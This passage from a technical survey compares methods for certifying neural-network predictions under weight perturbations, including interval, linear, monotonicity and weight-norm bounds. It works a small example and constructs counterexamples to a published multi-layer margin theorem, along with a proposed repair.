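| 3 | −3.4 to −2.6 | 0 |

A's weights on the first two neurons can fall to 0.8, so its logit is at least 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.28. B's weights on the same neurons can rise to 0.2 and 1.2, so its logit is at most 0.2 × 2.4 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.20. Since 1.28 exceeds 1.20, the prediction is safe at ε = 0.2.

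Both limits are exact here, as they were when only the first layer changed. In a deeper network, the range between them becomes wider than the true range, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same earlier values.

### The centre-and-radius formula

If layers $S$ and $N$ change, with $S$ before $N$, Weng and colleagues use their linear bounds from layer $S$ up to the layer just before $N$. At layer $N$ they switch to intervals and describe each hidden value by the centre $m$ and radius $r$ of its range, so that $m = (h^U + h^L)/2$ and $r = (h^U - h^L)/2$. With fixed weights, the limits would be $Wm \pm |W|r$ plus the bias. For changed weights, they widen these limits by one more term:

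$$Wm + b \ \pm\ \Big(|W|\,r + \varepsilon\|m\|_1 + \varepsilon\|r\|_1\Big)$$

After layer $N$, Weng and colleagues continue with ordinary intervals. They state the formula for a single ε and unchanged biases, and note that it extends to a different ε for each layer and to changed biases.

The published formula for the lower limit has a plus sign before $\varepsilon\|m\|_1$, which must be a misprint. If the hidden values were known exactly, $r$ would be zero, and the printed lower limit would rise as the weights became more uncertain. In the example at ε = 0.2, the printed formula gives a lower limit of 1.92 for the logit of A, but some weights in the box give a logit of 1.28. The results below use a minus sign.

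Even with the correct sign, the formula is looser than the corner products. Since hidden values are never negative, $m + r$ equals the upper limit $h^U$, and the two extra terms add up to ε times the sum of the upper limits. For a positive weight, the lower bound therefore multiplies the original weight by the smallest hidden value and the change in the weight by the largest, although a hidden value can't be at both ends of its range at once. When $w$ is at least ε, the formula gives $wh^L - \varepsilon h^U$, while the true minimum is $(w - \varepsilon)h^L$, so the formula is too low by $\varepsilon(h^U - h^L)$. For a negative weight, the lower bound is exact because both parts of the product are smallest at $h^U$, but the upper bound is loose in the same way.

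At ε = 0.2 the formula gives a lower limit of 1.6 − 0.2 × (2.4 + 0.6) = 1.0 for A's logit. This is below B's upper limit, which is still 1.20, so the formula can't certify robustness at this ε, but the corner products can.

### The joint tolerance of the example

Let ε lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so that neuron 2 is undecided and neuron 1 stays active. The corner products certify the prediction as long as

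$$2(1-\varepsilon)^2 > 0.2 + 4.2\varepsilon + 4\varepsilon^2$$

which holds up to about 0.209. The centre-and-radius formula replaces the left side with $2 - 4.2\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2$ and certifies only up to about 0.183.

Bounding the difference between the logits works better here too. The difference is a single output with weights (1, 0, −5), each of which can now move by 2ε, because A's weight can fall by ε while B's rises by ε. Neuron 3 stays at zero, so the smallest margin is

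$$(1-2\varepsilon)(2-2\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon(0.2+2\varepsilon) = 2 - 6.4\varepsilon$$

The squared terms happen to cancel, and the margin reaches zero at ε = 0.3125. This is the true tolerance, because one network in the box attains the minimum. In that network, the weights into neuron 1 are as low as possible and the weights into neuron 2 are as high as possible, while A's output weights have all fallen and B's have all risen.

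| Method, both layers perturbed | Separate logits | Difference of logits |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-and-radius formula | about 0.183 | about 0.240 |
| Corner products | about 0.209 | 0.3125 |

### Single-layer radii do not combine

The first layer of the example tolerates changes of up to 1 when only that layer is perturbed, and the second tolerates changes of up to about 0.455. If both layers change by these amounts at once, the prediction can change, and it can change even if both move by only the smaller amount. Suppose the first layer's weights change by up to 0.9 and the second layer's by up to 0.4, each within the radius for its own layer. The hidden values can then become 0.2, 2.0 and 0. With A's weights lowered by 0.4 and B's raised by 0.4, the logits are 1.32 for A and 2.88 for B, so the network predicts B.

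With separate limits $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the two layers, the smallest margin in the example is $2 - 2\varepsilon_1 - 4.4\varepsilon_2$, as long as $\varepsilon_1$ is at most 1 and $\varepsilon_2$ at most 0.5. A larger $\varepsilon_1$ therefore leaves a smaller range of $\varepsilon_2$ for which the margin stays positive. If $\varepsilon_1$ is half of the first layer's radius, $\varepsilon_2$ can be almost half of the second layer's.

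Such sharing isn't always safe either. Suppose that A's logit is fixed at 2 and B's logit is the product of two weights from different layers, both equal to 1. Either weight alone can grow by any amount less than 1 without changing the prediction. But if each grows by 0.5, half of its radius, B's logit becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the prediction changes. The joint tolerance is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

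Certifying a radius for each layer separately does not justify rounding all the layers at once. A valid certificate requires testing the limits for all layers together. One way is to keep the limits in fixed ratios, for example in proportion to the layers' rounding steps, and use bisection to find the largest common scale that passes the test.

### Keeping the weights as variables

Linear bounds can also cover several perturbed layers if products can be bounded linearly too. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) treats a network as a graph of operations. The graph starts from the input and the weights, and the user can let any of them vary. As in the single-layer case, the algorithm works back from the output and replaces each nonlinear operation with linear bounds. When both the weights and the hidden values vary, their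 products are nonlinear and need such bounds too. Xu and colleagues credit the bounds for products to earlier work on Transformers, which multiply computed quantities together even when their weights are fixed.

A product of two unknowns has simple linear bounds. Since neither $w - w^L$ nor $h - h^L$ can be negative, their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

$$wh \ \ge\ w^L h + h^L w - w^L h^L$$

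The right-hand side is linear in $w$ and $h$ together, so its graph is a plane, and it lies below the product. A similar argument gives a plane above it. In the example at ε = 0.3, neuron 1's weight in the margin lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and its hidden value lies between 1.4 and 2.6. The lower plane is $0.4h + 1.4w - 0.56$. At the original values, $w = 1$ and $h = 2$, it gives 1.64, while the product is 2. When $w$ and $h$ are both at their minimum, it gives the exact product, 0.56.

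Because the planes keep $w$ and $h$ as variables, the method can combine terms that depend on the same weight before taking the worst case. The result is linear in all the perturbed weights, and Hölder's inequality gives its minimum over an ε-box or an ℓ2 ball, as in the single-layer case.

The planes and the ReLU lines both depend on the ranges of intermediate values. Running the full backward procedure for every neuron gives tight ranges but takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues describe a hybrid that needs less computation because it finds the intermediate ranges with intervals and uses the backward procedure only for the output. Their software, auto_LiRPA, includes a script for weight perturbations that uses this hybrid by default but can also run the full procedure, according to its *Examples*.

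Xu and colleagues apply the method to the training loss instead of the margin. They bound how far the loss can rise when the weights of a three-layer network move within an ℓ2 ball, and train the network to keep this bound low. A bound on the loss can also serve as a certificate. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the network gives its true class a probability of at most one half. If the average loss over a set of examples stays below 0.05 for all weights in the ball, no such weights can misclassify more than about 7% of the set. But the bound doesn't identify which examples are safe, and different weights may misclassify different ones.

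### Linear bounds with interval coefficients

Sosnin and colleagues needed bounds for uncertain weights to study data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples. At each training step, they compute for every parameter an interval that contains all the values the attacker could have caused. To compute the next intervals, they have to bound the network's outputs for all weights in the current ones. The same calculation bounds the outputs for all weights in an ε-box.

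The method extends CROWN, the version of linear bounds that allows the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. It works back from the output, but the coefficients it collects are intervals because the weights are. At each ReLU, the choice of line depends on the sign of the coefficient. If the coefficient's interval contains zero, neither line is safe, so the method uses constant bounds for that neuron.

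Neuron 2 of the example is such a case. Its coefficient in the margin is zero with the original weights, but at ε = 0.3 it can lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. The hidden value lies between 0 and 0.8, so the neuron can lower the margin by at most 0.48. Neuron 1 contributes at least 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56, so the margin is at least 0.08, which matches the exact formula, 2 − 6.4 × 0.3. In a trained network, every weight with magnitude below ε can take either sign within the ε-box, so with a large ε the method often has to fall back on constants.

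Unlike the planes, this method doesn't keep the weights as variables, and its result depends on the order in which it multiplies the intervals. Suppose a hidden neuron has fixed weights (3, −2) and input (1, 1), so its value is 1, and the next weight lies between 1 and 3. Working forward, the method gives the exact output range, 1 to 3. Working backward, it first multiplies the uncertain weight by (3, −2), which gives coefficients between 3 and 9 and between −6 and −2, so their sum lies between −3 and 7. This range is too wide because the two coefficients depend on the same weight but are bounded separately. In other networks the backward order is better, because fixed weights can cancel before the uncertain values enter.

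Sosnin and colleagues compared linear bounds with plain interval propagation on networks trained to predict household electricity use, measuring the average width of the parameter intervals at the end of training. The linear bounds gave narrower intervals for deeper networks, while interval propagation could do better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments, they ran both and kept the tighter limit for each quantity. The widths in this comparison build up over many training steps and also depend on gradient bounds, so they are only indirect evidence of how large an ε a trained network could tolerate.

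For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, the time to compute the linear bounds grows as $m^2n^3$, compared with $mn^2$ for interval propagation. Sosnin and colleagues also note that both kinds of bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. When they certify a classification, they bound each logit separately, which in the example reduces the certified joint tolerance by a third even when the limits on each logit are exact.

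### Bounds from derivatives

Another approach bounds the output by checking whether it rises or falls with each uncertain quantity. If the output can only rise when a weight rises, it is lowest at the weight's lower limit. Meyer (2023) extends this idea in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* with a technique called mixed monotonicity. He first uses interval arithmetic to bound the derivative of the output with respect to every input, weight and bias. If a derivative can have either sign, he takes the sign at the midpoint of the derivative's range and subtracts a penalty from the lower bound. The penalty is the steepest possible slope in the other direction times the width of the uncertain quantity's range.

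In the example at ε = 0.3, the margin rises with the first-layer weights of neuron 1, so the method sets them to their lower limits. The coefficient of neuron 2 in the margin lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the margin may rise or fall with the two weights that feed this neuron. The method sets both weights to their lower limits, where the neuron outputs zero, and subtracts 0.6 × 0.6 for each weight. The resulting bound is 0.56 − 0.72 = −0.16, which is too low for a certificate.

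Meyer's algorithm then repeats the calculation for smaller parts of the network and keeps the tightest result. When it treats the second layer as a separate function with uncertain hidden values, the penalty is only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The bound becomes 0.08, which is exact.

Meyer compared this method with a symbolic one, which keeps a formula for each neuron in terms of all the uncertain quantities, and a list of error terms. With fixed weights, the formula is linear in the input and takes little memory. With uncertain weights, it contains a term for every product of weights along a path through the network. Meyer calculated that the symbolic method would need up to 215 GB of memory for three layers of 20 neurons.

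He ran both on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, and drew random limits between −1 and 1 for every input, weight and bias. The table shows the Euclidean norm of the widths of the output intervals, averaged over ten runs on a laptop:

| Layers | Mixed monotonicity, width | Time | Symbolic method, width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 21.2 | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 0.25 s | 263 | 368 s |
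| 3 | 2,144 | 0.64 s | out of memory | – |
| 6 | 2.9 million | 4.2 s | – | – |
| 10 | 44 billion | 18 s | – | – |

The widths grow about tenfold with each layer, but much of this growth reflects how far the outputs can actually vary. If the limits are uniformly random, the upper limit of a weight averages one third. A network with all its weights at their upper limits would multiply its hidden values by nearly seven at each layer of 20 neurons. The weight intervals are also far wider than rounding would cause, so the table is little guide to how trained networks behave under small perturbations.

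Meyer knew of no comparable earlier method, although Weng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had both published bounds for uncertain weights in 2020. His comparison also leaves out plain interval propagation with corner products, which can give tighter bounds than mixed monotonicity even for a single multiplication. If a weight lies between −3 and 1 and a hidden value between 0 and 1, the smallest corner product is −3, which is the exact lower bound. Mixed monotonicity gives a looser bound of −4. It treats the product as decreasing in the hidden value, which gives −3, then subtracts a penalty of 1 because the weight might be positive.

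The method has the practical advantage of also handling activation functions that both rise and fall, such as SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. On SiLU networks with ten layers of 100 neurons, it took about 47 minutes and 0.9 GB of memory. Meyer estimates that the time grows with the cube of both the width and the depth.

### When the new weights are known

All these methods cover a set of possible weights. After quantization, however, the engineer knows the exact weights, so running the new network once on a fixed input shows whether its prediction has changed. A proof is still necessary if the input can vary over a region, and repeating it from scratch after every update takes a lot of computation.

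*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) speeds up this repetition by reusing the proof for the original network. A complete verifier typically splits a hard problem into cases by assuming that certain ReLUs are active or inactive, until it can decide every case from its bounds. The paper's tool, IVAN, records the tree of splits, removes those that helped little, and starts the proof for the updated network from the rest. In a small worked example, the original proof needed nine bound calculations and the updated one needed three. IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verification from scratch on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 3.8 times faster on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each proof covers only one exact set of weights, so it does not apply if a memory fault later changes them.

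## Margin bounds from the sizes of the weights

Linear and interval bounds apply to individual neurons. Tsai and colleagues instead use a single number for each later layer, the maximum factor by which it can magnify an error. They use these numbers to derive an upper bound on the change in the margin, first for one perturbed layer and then for several. The bound for one layer is correct but often loose. The extension to several layers contains an error, and on some networks it certifies a prediction that can fail.

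### One perturbed layer

Suppose only layer $N$ changes, and each of its weights moves by at most ε. As in the linear method, the layer's input $z^{(N-1)}$ is known, so each pre-activation moves by at most $\varepsilon\|z^{(N-1)}\|_1$. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so each hidden value also moves by at most this much.

A neuron in the next layer multiplies these hidden values by its weights and adds them up. If each value is off by at most $e$, the sum is off by at most $e$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in that neuron's row. Let $R_k$ be the largest such row sum in layer $k$. Each later hidden layer $k$ multiplies the largest error by at most $R_k$.

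At the output, the margin of class $c$ over class $j$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden values, and its weights are the difference between the two classes' rows. The last factor is therefore the ℓ1 distance between the rows:

$$D = \|W^{(K)}_c - W^{(K)}_j\|_1$$

Multiplying everything together gives Theorem 1 of Tsai and colleagues. For $N < K$, the margin changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\, \|z^{(N-1)}\|_1\, R_{N+1} R_{N+2} \cdots R_{K-1}\, D$$

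The bound is proportional to ε, so the certified radius against a given rival is the margin divided by all the other factors.

A separate lemma shows that changing the output layer's weights changes the margin by at most $2\varepsilon\|z^{(K-1)}\|_1$. This limit is exact, and the linear method gives the same one.

For the first layer of the example, $\|x\|_1$ is 2 and there are no hidden layers in between. The rows of A and B differ by (1, 0, −5), so $D$ is 6. The margin can fall by at most 12ε, so the certified radius is 2/12, or 1/6, while the true tolerance is 1.

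Neuron 3 causes the whole loss because it contributes 5 of the 6 units in $D$, even though it stays switched off until ε reaches 1.5. Without it, $D$ is 1, the margin falls by at most 2ε, and the certified radius is exactly 1. Checking which neurons can't switch on at the chosen ε, and leaving their weights out of $D$, gives the same improvement without altering the network.

### Cost and tightness

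The formula needs very little computation. The row sums depend only on the network, so one calculation serves every input. Each input then requires an ordinary evaluation of the network and one division per rival class. The linear method of Weng and colleagues has to substitute back through the layers at each step of the bisection.

Tsai and colleagues mention this drawback and describe their analysis as tight. They say the bound for a three-layer network equals the worst case if the output weights are all positive, one class's output weights are all larger than the other's, and every row of the middle layer has the same sum of absolute weights. These conditions aren't sufficient. Suppose the middle layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output rows are (2, 2) and (1, 1). If all the neurons are active, the margin is $(h_1 + h_2) + (h_1 - h_2) = 2h_1$. An error of $e$ in each of the hidden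 values $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the margin by at most $2e$, but the formula allows $2 \times 2 \times e = 4e$.

The formula misses such cancellations because it uses only the absolute values of the weights. In the earlier example with the margin $2h - h$ and $h$ between 1 and 3, the formula allows the margin to change by 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 from its central value of 2. It therefore guarantees only that the margin is at least −2, compared with −1 for intervals and 1 for substitution.

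Linear bounds are not always tighter, however. Removing neuron 3 from the example network makes the formula exact, but it doesn't help the method of Weng and colleagues, which already treats that neuron as inactive:

| First layer perturbed | Full example | Without neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from weight sizes | 0.167 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, separate logits | about 0.365 | about 0.365 |
| Intervals, difference of logits | 1 | 1 |
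| True tolerance | 1 | 1 |

Interval bounds on the difference of logits are always at least as tight as the formula's bound. They use each neuron's own row sum and each hidden value's own range, while the formula replaces both with the largest in the layer. The gap between the two bounds grows with depth, because the formula multiplies the error by the largest row sum at every layer, even if most rows have much smaller sums.

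Even moderate row sums lead to a small radius after a few layers. Consider a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, in which the absolute weights average 0.05 and all rows in a layer have equal sums. The second layer multiplies the error by 6.4 and the third by 3.2. If the input has an ℓ1 norm of 100 and $D$ is 2, a change of ε in the first layer can move the margin by up to 4,096ε according to the formula. A margin of 10 then gives a certified radius of about 0.0024.

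In their main experiments, Tsai and colleagues use the bound as part of a training loss, then measure accuracy under weight PGD and the gap between training and test accuracy. They do not report certified radii there, so their results don't show how tight the formula is on trained networks.

### Several perturbed layers

When every layer changes, Theorem 2 gives each layer its own error term. Layer $k$ has its own limit $\varepsilon_k$, and the margin changes by at most

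$$D \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \varepsilon_k\, \|z^{(k-1)*}\|_1\, R_{k+1} \cdots R_{K-1} \;+\; 2\varepsilon_K \|z^{(K-1)*}\|_1$$

Each term resembles the single-layer bound, except that the layer's input is uncertain. The values $z^{(k)*}$ are meant to give the largest possible ℓ1 norm of that input. Tsai and colleagues compute them by raising every weight by the largest allowed change and running the network. In the first layer, where an input can be negative, they instead move each weight in the direction of the input's sign. The first term uses the original input, so $z^{(0)*} = x$.

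The row sums $R_k$ still use the original weights, which is valid because the proof splits a layer's error into two parts. The first part is the error from earlier layers, multiplied by the original weights. The second part is the change in the layer's own weights, multiplied by the perturbed input. The layer's own term in the bound covers this second part.

Theorem 3 covers the case where only a selected set of layers changes. It keeps only the terms for those layers and raises only their weights when computing $z^{(k)*}$.

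In the example network with both layers perturbed by ε, raising the first-layer weights gives hidden values of 2 + 2ε, 0.2 + 2ε and 0. The theorem certifies the prediction as long as

$$12\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon(2.2 + 4\varepsilon) < 2$$

which holds up to about 0.115. If we leave out neuron 3, the limit rises to about 0.240, the same as for the centre-and-radius formula applied to the difference of logits. The true joint tolerance is 0.3125.

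### A counterexample

The published theorem holds in that example, but it can fail in a network with three layers. The counterexamples here are new calculations, not published findings. Take a network with an input of 1 and the following weights:

| Layer | Original weights | Weights changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First, into two neurons | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Second, into one neuron | (1, −1) | (1.1, −0.9) |
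| Output, class A | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output, class B | 0 | −0.1 |

With the original weights, the two first-layer neurons cancel, so the second layer outputs 0 and the margin of A over B is 0. Let every weight vary by up to 0.1. The largest row sum in the second layer is 2, and $D$ is 1. Raising all the weights gives first-layer values of 1.1 and 1.1 and a second-layer value of 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.22. The three error terms are then:

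| Perturbed layer | Calculation | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1 × 2.2 × 1 | 0.22 |
| Output | 2 × 0.1 × 0.22 | 0.044 |

According to Theorem 2, the margin is therefore at most 0.464. But the changed weights in the first table give a second-layer value of 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40 and a margin of 1.2 × 0.40 = 0.48, which is the largest in the box.

Theorem 3 fails on the same network even if the second layer stays fixed. Raising the first-layer weights leaves the two neurons equal, so the second layer still outputs 0 and the theorem limits the margin to 0.20. But first-layer weights of 1.1 and 0.9 give a second-layer value of 0.2, and changing the output weights as before then gives a margin of 0.24, above that limit.

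The original margin in this network is zero, so there is no prediction to certify. In a slightly larger network, the error can also produce a false certificate. This network has the same input of 1 and the same two first-layer neurons, but its second layer has five neurons. The first of these has weights (1, 0), and the other four have weights (−1, 1). Class A has an output weight of 1 on the first neuron, and all other output weights are zero. The network predicts A with a margin of 1.

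If the weights of the first and output layers change by up to 0.2, the first layer's term is 0.2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4. Raising the first layer's weights makes the second layer output 1.2 and four zeros, so the output layer's term is 2 × 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.48. The theorem limits the fall in the margin to 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88 and so certifies the prediction.

If the first-layer weights change to 0.8 and 1.2, the second layer outputs 0.8 from its first neuron and 0.4 from each of the other four. If all of A's output weights also fall by 0.2 and all of B's rise by 0.2, A's logit becomes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 and B's becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.48, so the network predicts B.

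The all-layer theorem can also give a false certificate. With 40 neurons instead of four and ε = 0.05 in every layer, it bounds the drop in the margin at about 0.74, but some weights in the box reduce the margin from 1 to −0.035, a drop of 1.035.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The mistake is in Appendix A.3.1 of the full paper, where Tsai and colleagues claim that raising every weight gives the largest possible ℓ1 norm of the hidden values at each layer. They argue that hidden values are never negative, so raising a neuron's weights can only raise its output. This is true of a single layer with a fixed input. But raising the weights of an earlier layer also raises the inputs to later neurons, and a neuron's output falls when an input with a negative weight rises. In the first counterexample, the second-layer neuron is largest when one of its inputs rises and the other falls.

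The proof of Theorem 2 is correct until its last step, which replaces the norms of the perturbed hidden values with the norms computed by this rule. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the same replacement.

The paper's stated assumptions do not exclude the counterexamples. The paper requires an activation function that is non-negative, never decreases and never increases the distance between two numbers. The ReLU satisfies all three conditions, and the weights may have any sign. The NeurIPS version contains the same theorems, and its checklist refers to the same section for the full set of assumptions.

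The rule is still correct if every weight in the hidden layers after the first is non-negative after being raised, because larger inputs then always produce larger outputs. This rarely applies to trained networks, which usually have many negative weights. The rule is also correct for two-layer networks, and more generally when only two adjacent layers change, because the first of them has a known input.

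The formula for the error terms also contains a misprint, a missing transpose that turns the largest row sum into the largest column sum. As printed, the formula gives a limit of 0.364 in the first counterexample instead of 0.464. The appendix and Theorem 1 use row sums, as does a companion paper, *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), which bounds the margin when the input and the weights change together. That paper raises every weight in the same way. If we hold the input fixed, its all-layer theorem gives the same limit of 0.464, so the first counterexample applies to it as well.

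The proceedings page for the NeurIPS paper shows no correction. Evans and Tanner discuss the theorems in an appendix and call the two multi-layer bounds pessimistic. The bounds may well be pessimistic for most trained networks, since the row sums can overestimate the error by much more than the faulty rule underestimates it. But a certificate has to hold for every network, and the published formula doesn't guarantee that.

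### Repairing the bound

The theorem becomes valid if we replace the norms $\|z^{(k)*}\|_1$ with upper bounds on the ℓ1 norms of the perturbed hidden values, which interval bound propagation can compute. In the first counterexample, the first-layer values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the second-layer value is at most 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40. The output layer's term becomes 2 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.08, and the total is 0.50, which is above the true maximum of 0.48.

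Simpler limits also work. Replacing every raised weight that is still negative with zero removes the need to track lower limits. Alternatively, one can use only the sizes of the weights, because a layer multiplies the ℓ1 norm of its input by at most its largest column sum. In a layer with $n$ neurons, changes of up to ε can increase that sum by at most $n\varepsilon$. The four rules compare as follows in the first counterexample:

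| Rule for the second-layer value | Limit on the value | Limit on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raise every weight (published) | 0.22, too low | 0.464, too low |
| Interval upper limit | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negative weights set to zero | 1.21 | 0.662 |
| Column sums | 2.42 | 0.904 |
| True maximum | 0.40 | 0.48 |

In the network with the false certificate, intervals show that the second-layer values can sum to as much as 1.2 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.8. This raises the output layer's term from 0.48 to 1.12, so the repaired theorem does not certify the prediction.

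The interval version of the repair is of little use for certification. Once we have calculated intervals for the hidden layers, we can extend them to the difference of logits with almost no extra computation, and the result is never looser than that of the repaired formula. In the first counterexample, this gives exactly 0.48. The formula is more useful for showing how the bound depends on the weights, for instance when designing a training loss.

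Tsai and colleagues also state a version for convolutional networks, which raises weights in the same way and so needs the same repair. They write each convolution as a large matrix and let all its entries vary, including those that are always zero because a filter covers only a small patch of the image. This loosens the bound. Each output of a 5 × 5 filter on a 28 × 28 image depends on only 25 of the 784 pixels, but the formula sums over all of them. If all the pixels are equally bright, the first layer's error term is about 31 times larger than necessary.

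### A bound on the Euclidean change

Evans and Tanner give a similar bound for the total Euclidean size of the change, in any number of layers. It uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the logits can move for each unit of change in the weights. To change the prediction, the weight change $\Delta\theta$ must satisfy

$$f_c - f_j \ \le\ \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\Delta\theta\|_2$$

for some rival $j$. The factor √2 is there because the margin is the difference of two logits.

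For one perturbed layer, $L$ is the Euclidean norm of the layer's input times the spectral norm of the product of all later weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the example network, with the first layer perturbed, $L$ is about 7.35 and the certified Euclidean radius is about 0.192, while the true Euclidean tolerance is √2, or about 1.41. Neuron 3 again accounts for most of the gap between the two.

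This way of calculating $L$ works for the ten-layer linear network on which Evans and Tanner tested it, but it can fail when there are ReLUs between the later layers. Suppose one layer computes $h$ and $-h$ and the next adds them. The product of the two matrices is zero, but with ReLUs in between, the network computes $|h|$. Multiplying the spectral norms of the separate matrices gives a safe constant, but a looser bound.

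Evans and Tanner also applied the bound to pruning, which sets some weights to zero to make a network smaller. They had trained an image classifier, ResNet18, to behave normally until someone pruned it and then to misclassify images that contained a trigger. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they compared the right-hand side of the inequality with the effect of pruning:

| Weights pruned | Largest change in the margin, by the bound | Margin after pruning |
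|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The bound rules out a change of class at 10%, and the class actually changes at 17%. Evans and Tanner describe the threshold as provable under their assumptions, but they only estimated $L$, from the slope of the logits at the current weights. That slope can become steeper when several layers change.

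For a valid certificate, $L$ must bound the slope at all the weights in the ball, and finding such a constant again requires limits on the perturbed weights and hidden values. The slope at the current weights is not enough. Suppose that A's logit is fixed at 10 and B's is the product of two weights from different layers, both equal to 1. The margin is 9 and the slope at the current weights is √2. With this slope as $L$, the inequality would rule out a change of class for any perturbation smaller than 4.5. But raising both weights to 3.5 is a Euclidean change of about 3.54, and it gives B a logit of 12.25, which is higher than A's.

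## Training networks to tolerate weight perturbations

The bounds so far apply to a network that has already been trained. Training can also produce a network that tolerates larger perturbations, or one for which a given method can certify larger perturbations. These are separate goals, and Tsai and colleagues measure progress only towards the first in their experiments.

### Why worst-case training is awkward

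The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training. At each step, an attack changes the input to raise the loss, and then an update changes the weights to lower it. For weight perturbations, the corresponding problem is

$$\min_W \ \max_{\hat W \in B_\varepsilon(W)} \ \ell\big(f(x; \hat W), c\big)$$

where $B_\varepsilon(W)$ is the ε-box around $W$ and $c$ is the true class. Now both steps change the weights. The problem still makes sense, because $W$ is the centre of the box and $\hat W$ is a point inside it, but a training program has to keep the two apart. Suppose the loss is $(w-1)^2$, the current weight is 1.2 and ε is 0.1. The attack moves the weight to 1.3, where the gradient is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, applying the update to the attacked weight gives 1.24, which is further from the minimum than before. Applying the same update to the original weight gives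 1.14.

Running a separate attack on the weights for each image also takes a lot of computation. One network can process a whole batch of altered images together, but if each image had its own worst-case weights, each would need its own network. An attack also gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, so training against it may miss weights that cause a higher loss.

Tsai and colleagues therefore replace the inner maximization with an upper bound on the loss. If no weights in the box lower the margin by more than Ψ, then any loss that decreases as the margin grows can't exceed its value when the original margin is reduced by Ψ. This bound depends only on the original weights, so training becomes an ordinary minimization.

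### The surrogate ramp loss

The ramp loss turns a margin $t$ into a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin γ:

$$\phi_\gamma(t) = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1 - t/\gamma)\big)$$

Let $M$ be the margin of the true class over its strongest rival. If hidden layer $N$ is the perturbed layer, the surrogate loss is $\phi_\gamma(M - \Psi)$, with

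$$\Psi = 2\varepsilon\, \|x\|_1\, C_1 \cdots C_{N-1}\, R_{N+1} \cdots R_{K-1}\, \max_j \|W^{(K)}_j\|_1$$

Here $R_k$ is again the largest row sum of absolute weights in layer $k$, and $C_k$ is the largest column sum. The formula is looser than the single-layer margin bound because it replaces the size of the layer's actual input with a product of column sums and $\|x\|_1$, and the distance between two output rows with twice the largest row sum.

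The surrogate loss is at least the worst-case error, which is 1 if some weights in the box misclassify the example and 0 otherwise. It is at most 1, and it is zero whenever $M - \Psi$ is at least γ. Tsai and colleagues state this lemma for any layer, but the proof covers only hidden layers. For the output layer, the formula is too small if the absolute output weights in every row sum to less than 1.

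When the first layer of the example network is perturbed, Ψ is 2ε × 2 × 7 = 28ε. At ε = 0.05 this is 1.4, which reduces the margin from 2 to 0.6, and the surrogate loss with γ = 1 is 0.4. The true worst-case error is 0, because this layer tolerates changes of up to 1.

### The generalization theorem

A low surrogate loss on the training examples does not guarantee robustness on new ones. The difference between the two is the generalization gap, and Tsai and colleagues bound it with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Give each of the $n$ training examples a random sign $\nu_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class whose losses match the signs best. The complexity is the average match over all choices of signs:

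$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_\nu \Big[ \sup_f \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \nu_i\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \Big]$$

A class with only one function has a complexity of zero, because the signs cancel on average. If a class is so flexible that it can produce a loss of 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, its complexity is one half. Functions from such a class can do well on the training examples by memorizing them, so good training results are weak evidence that they will do well on new examples.

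The theorem says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training examples, every network in the class satisfies

$$R \ \le\ R_n + \frac{1}{\gamma}\big(\mathcal{R}_M + \mathcal{R}_\Psi\big) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side, $R$, is the probability that some weights in the box misclassify a new example. $R_n$ is the share of training examples whose margin is at most γ + Ψ. $\mathcal{R}_M$ comes from an existing bound for unperturbed networks and grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. The last term depends only on δ and the number of examples, and is about 0.13 for 1,000 examples and δ = 5%.

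Weight perturbations add the term

$$\mathcal{R}_\Psi = \frac{2\varepsilon}{n}\, \sup\big(C_1 \cdots C_{N-1} R_{N+1} \cdots R_K\big) \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|x_i\|_1^2}$$

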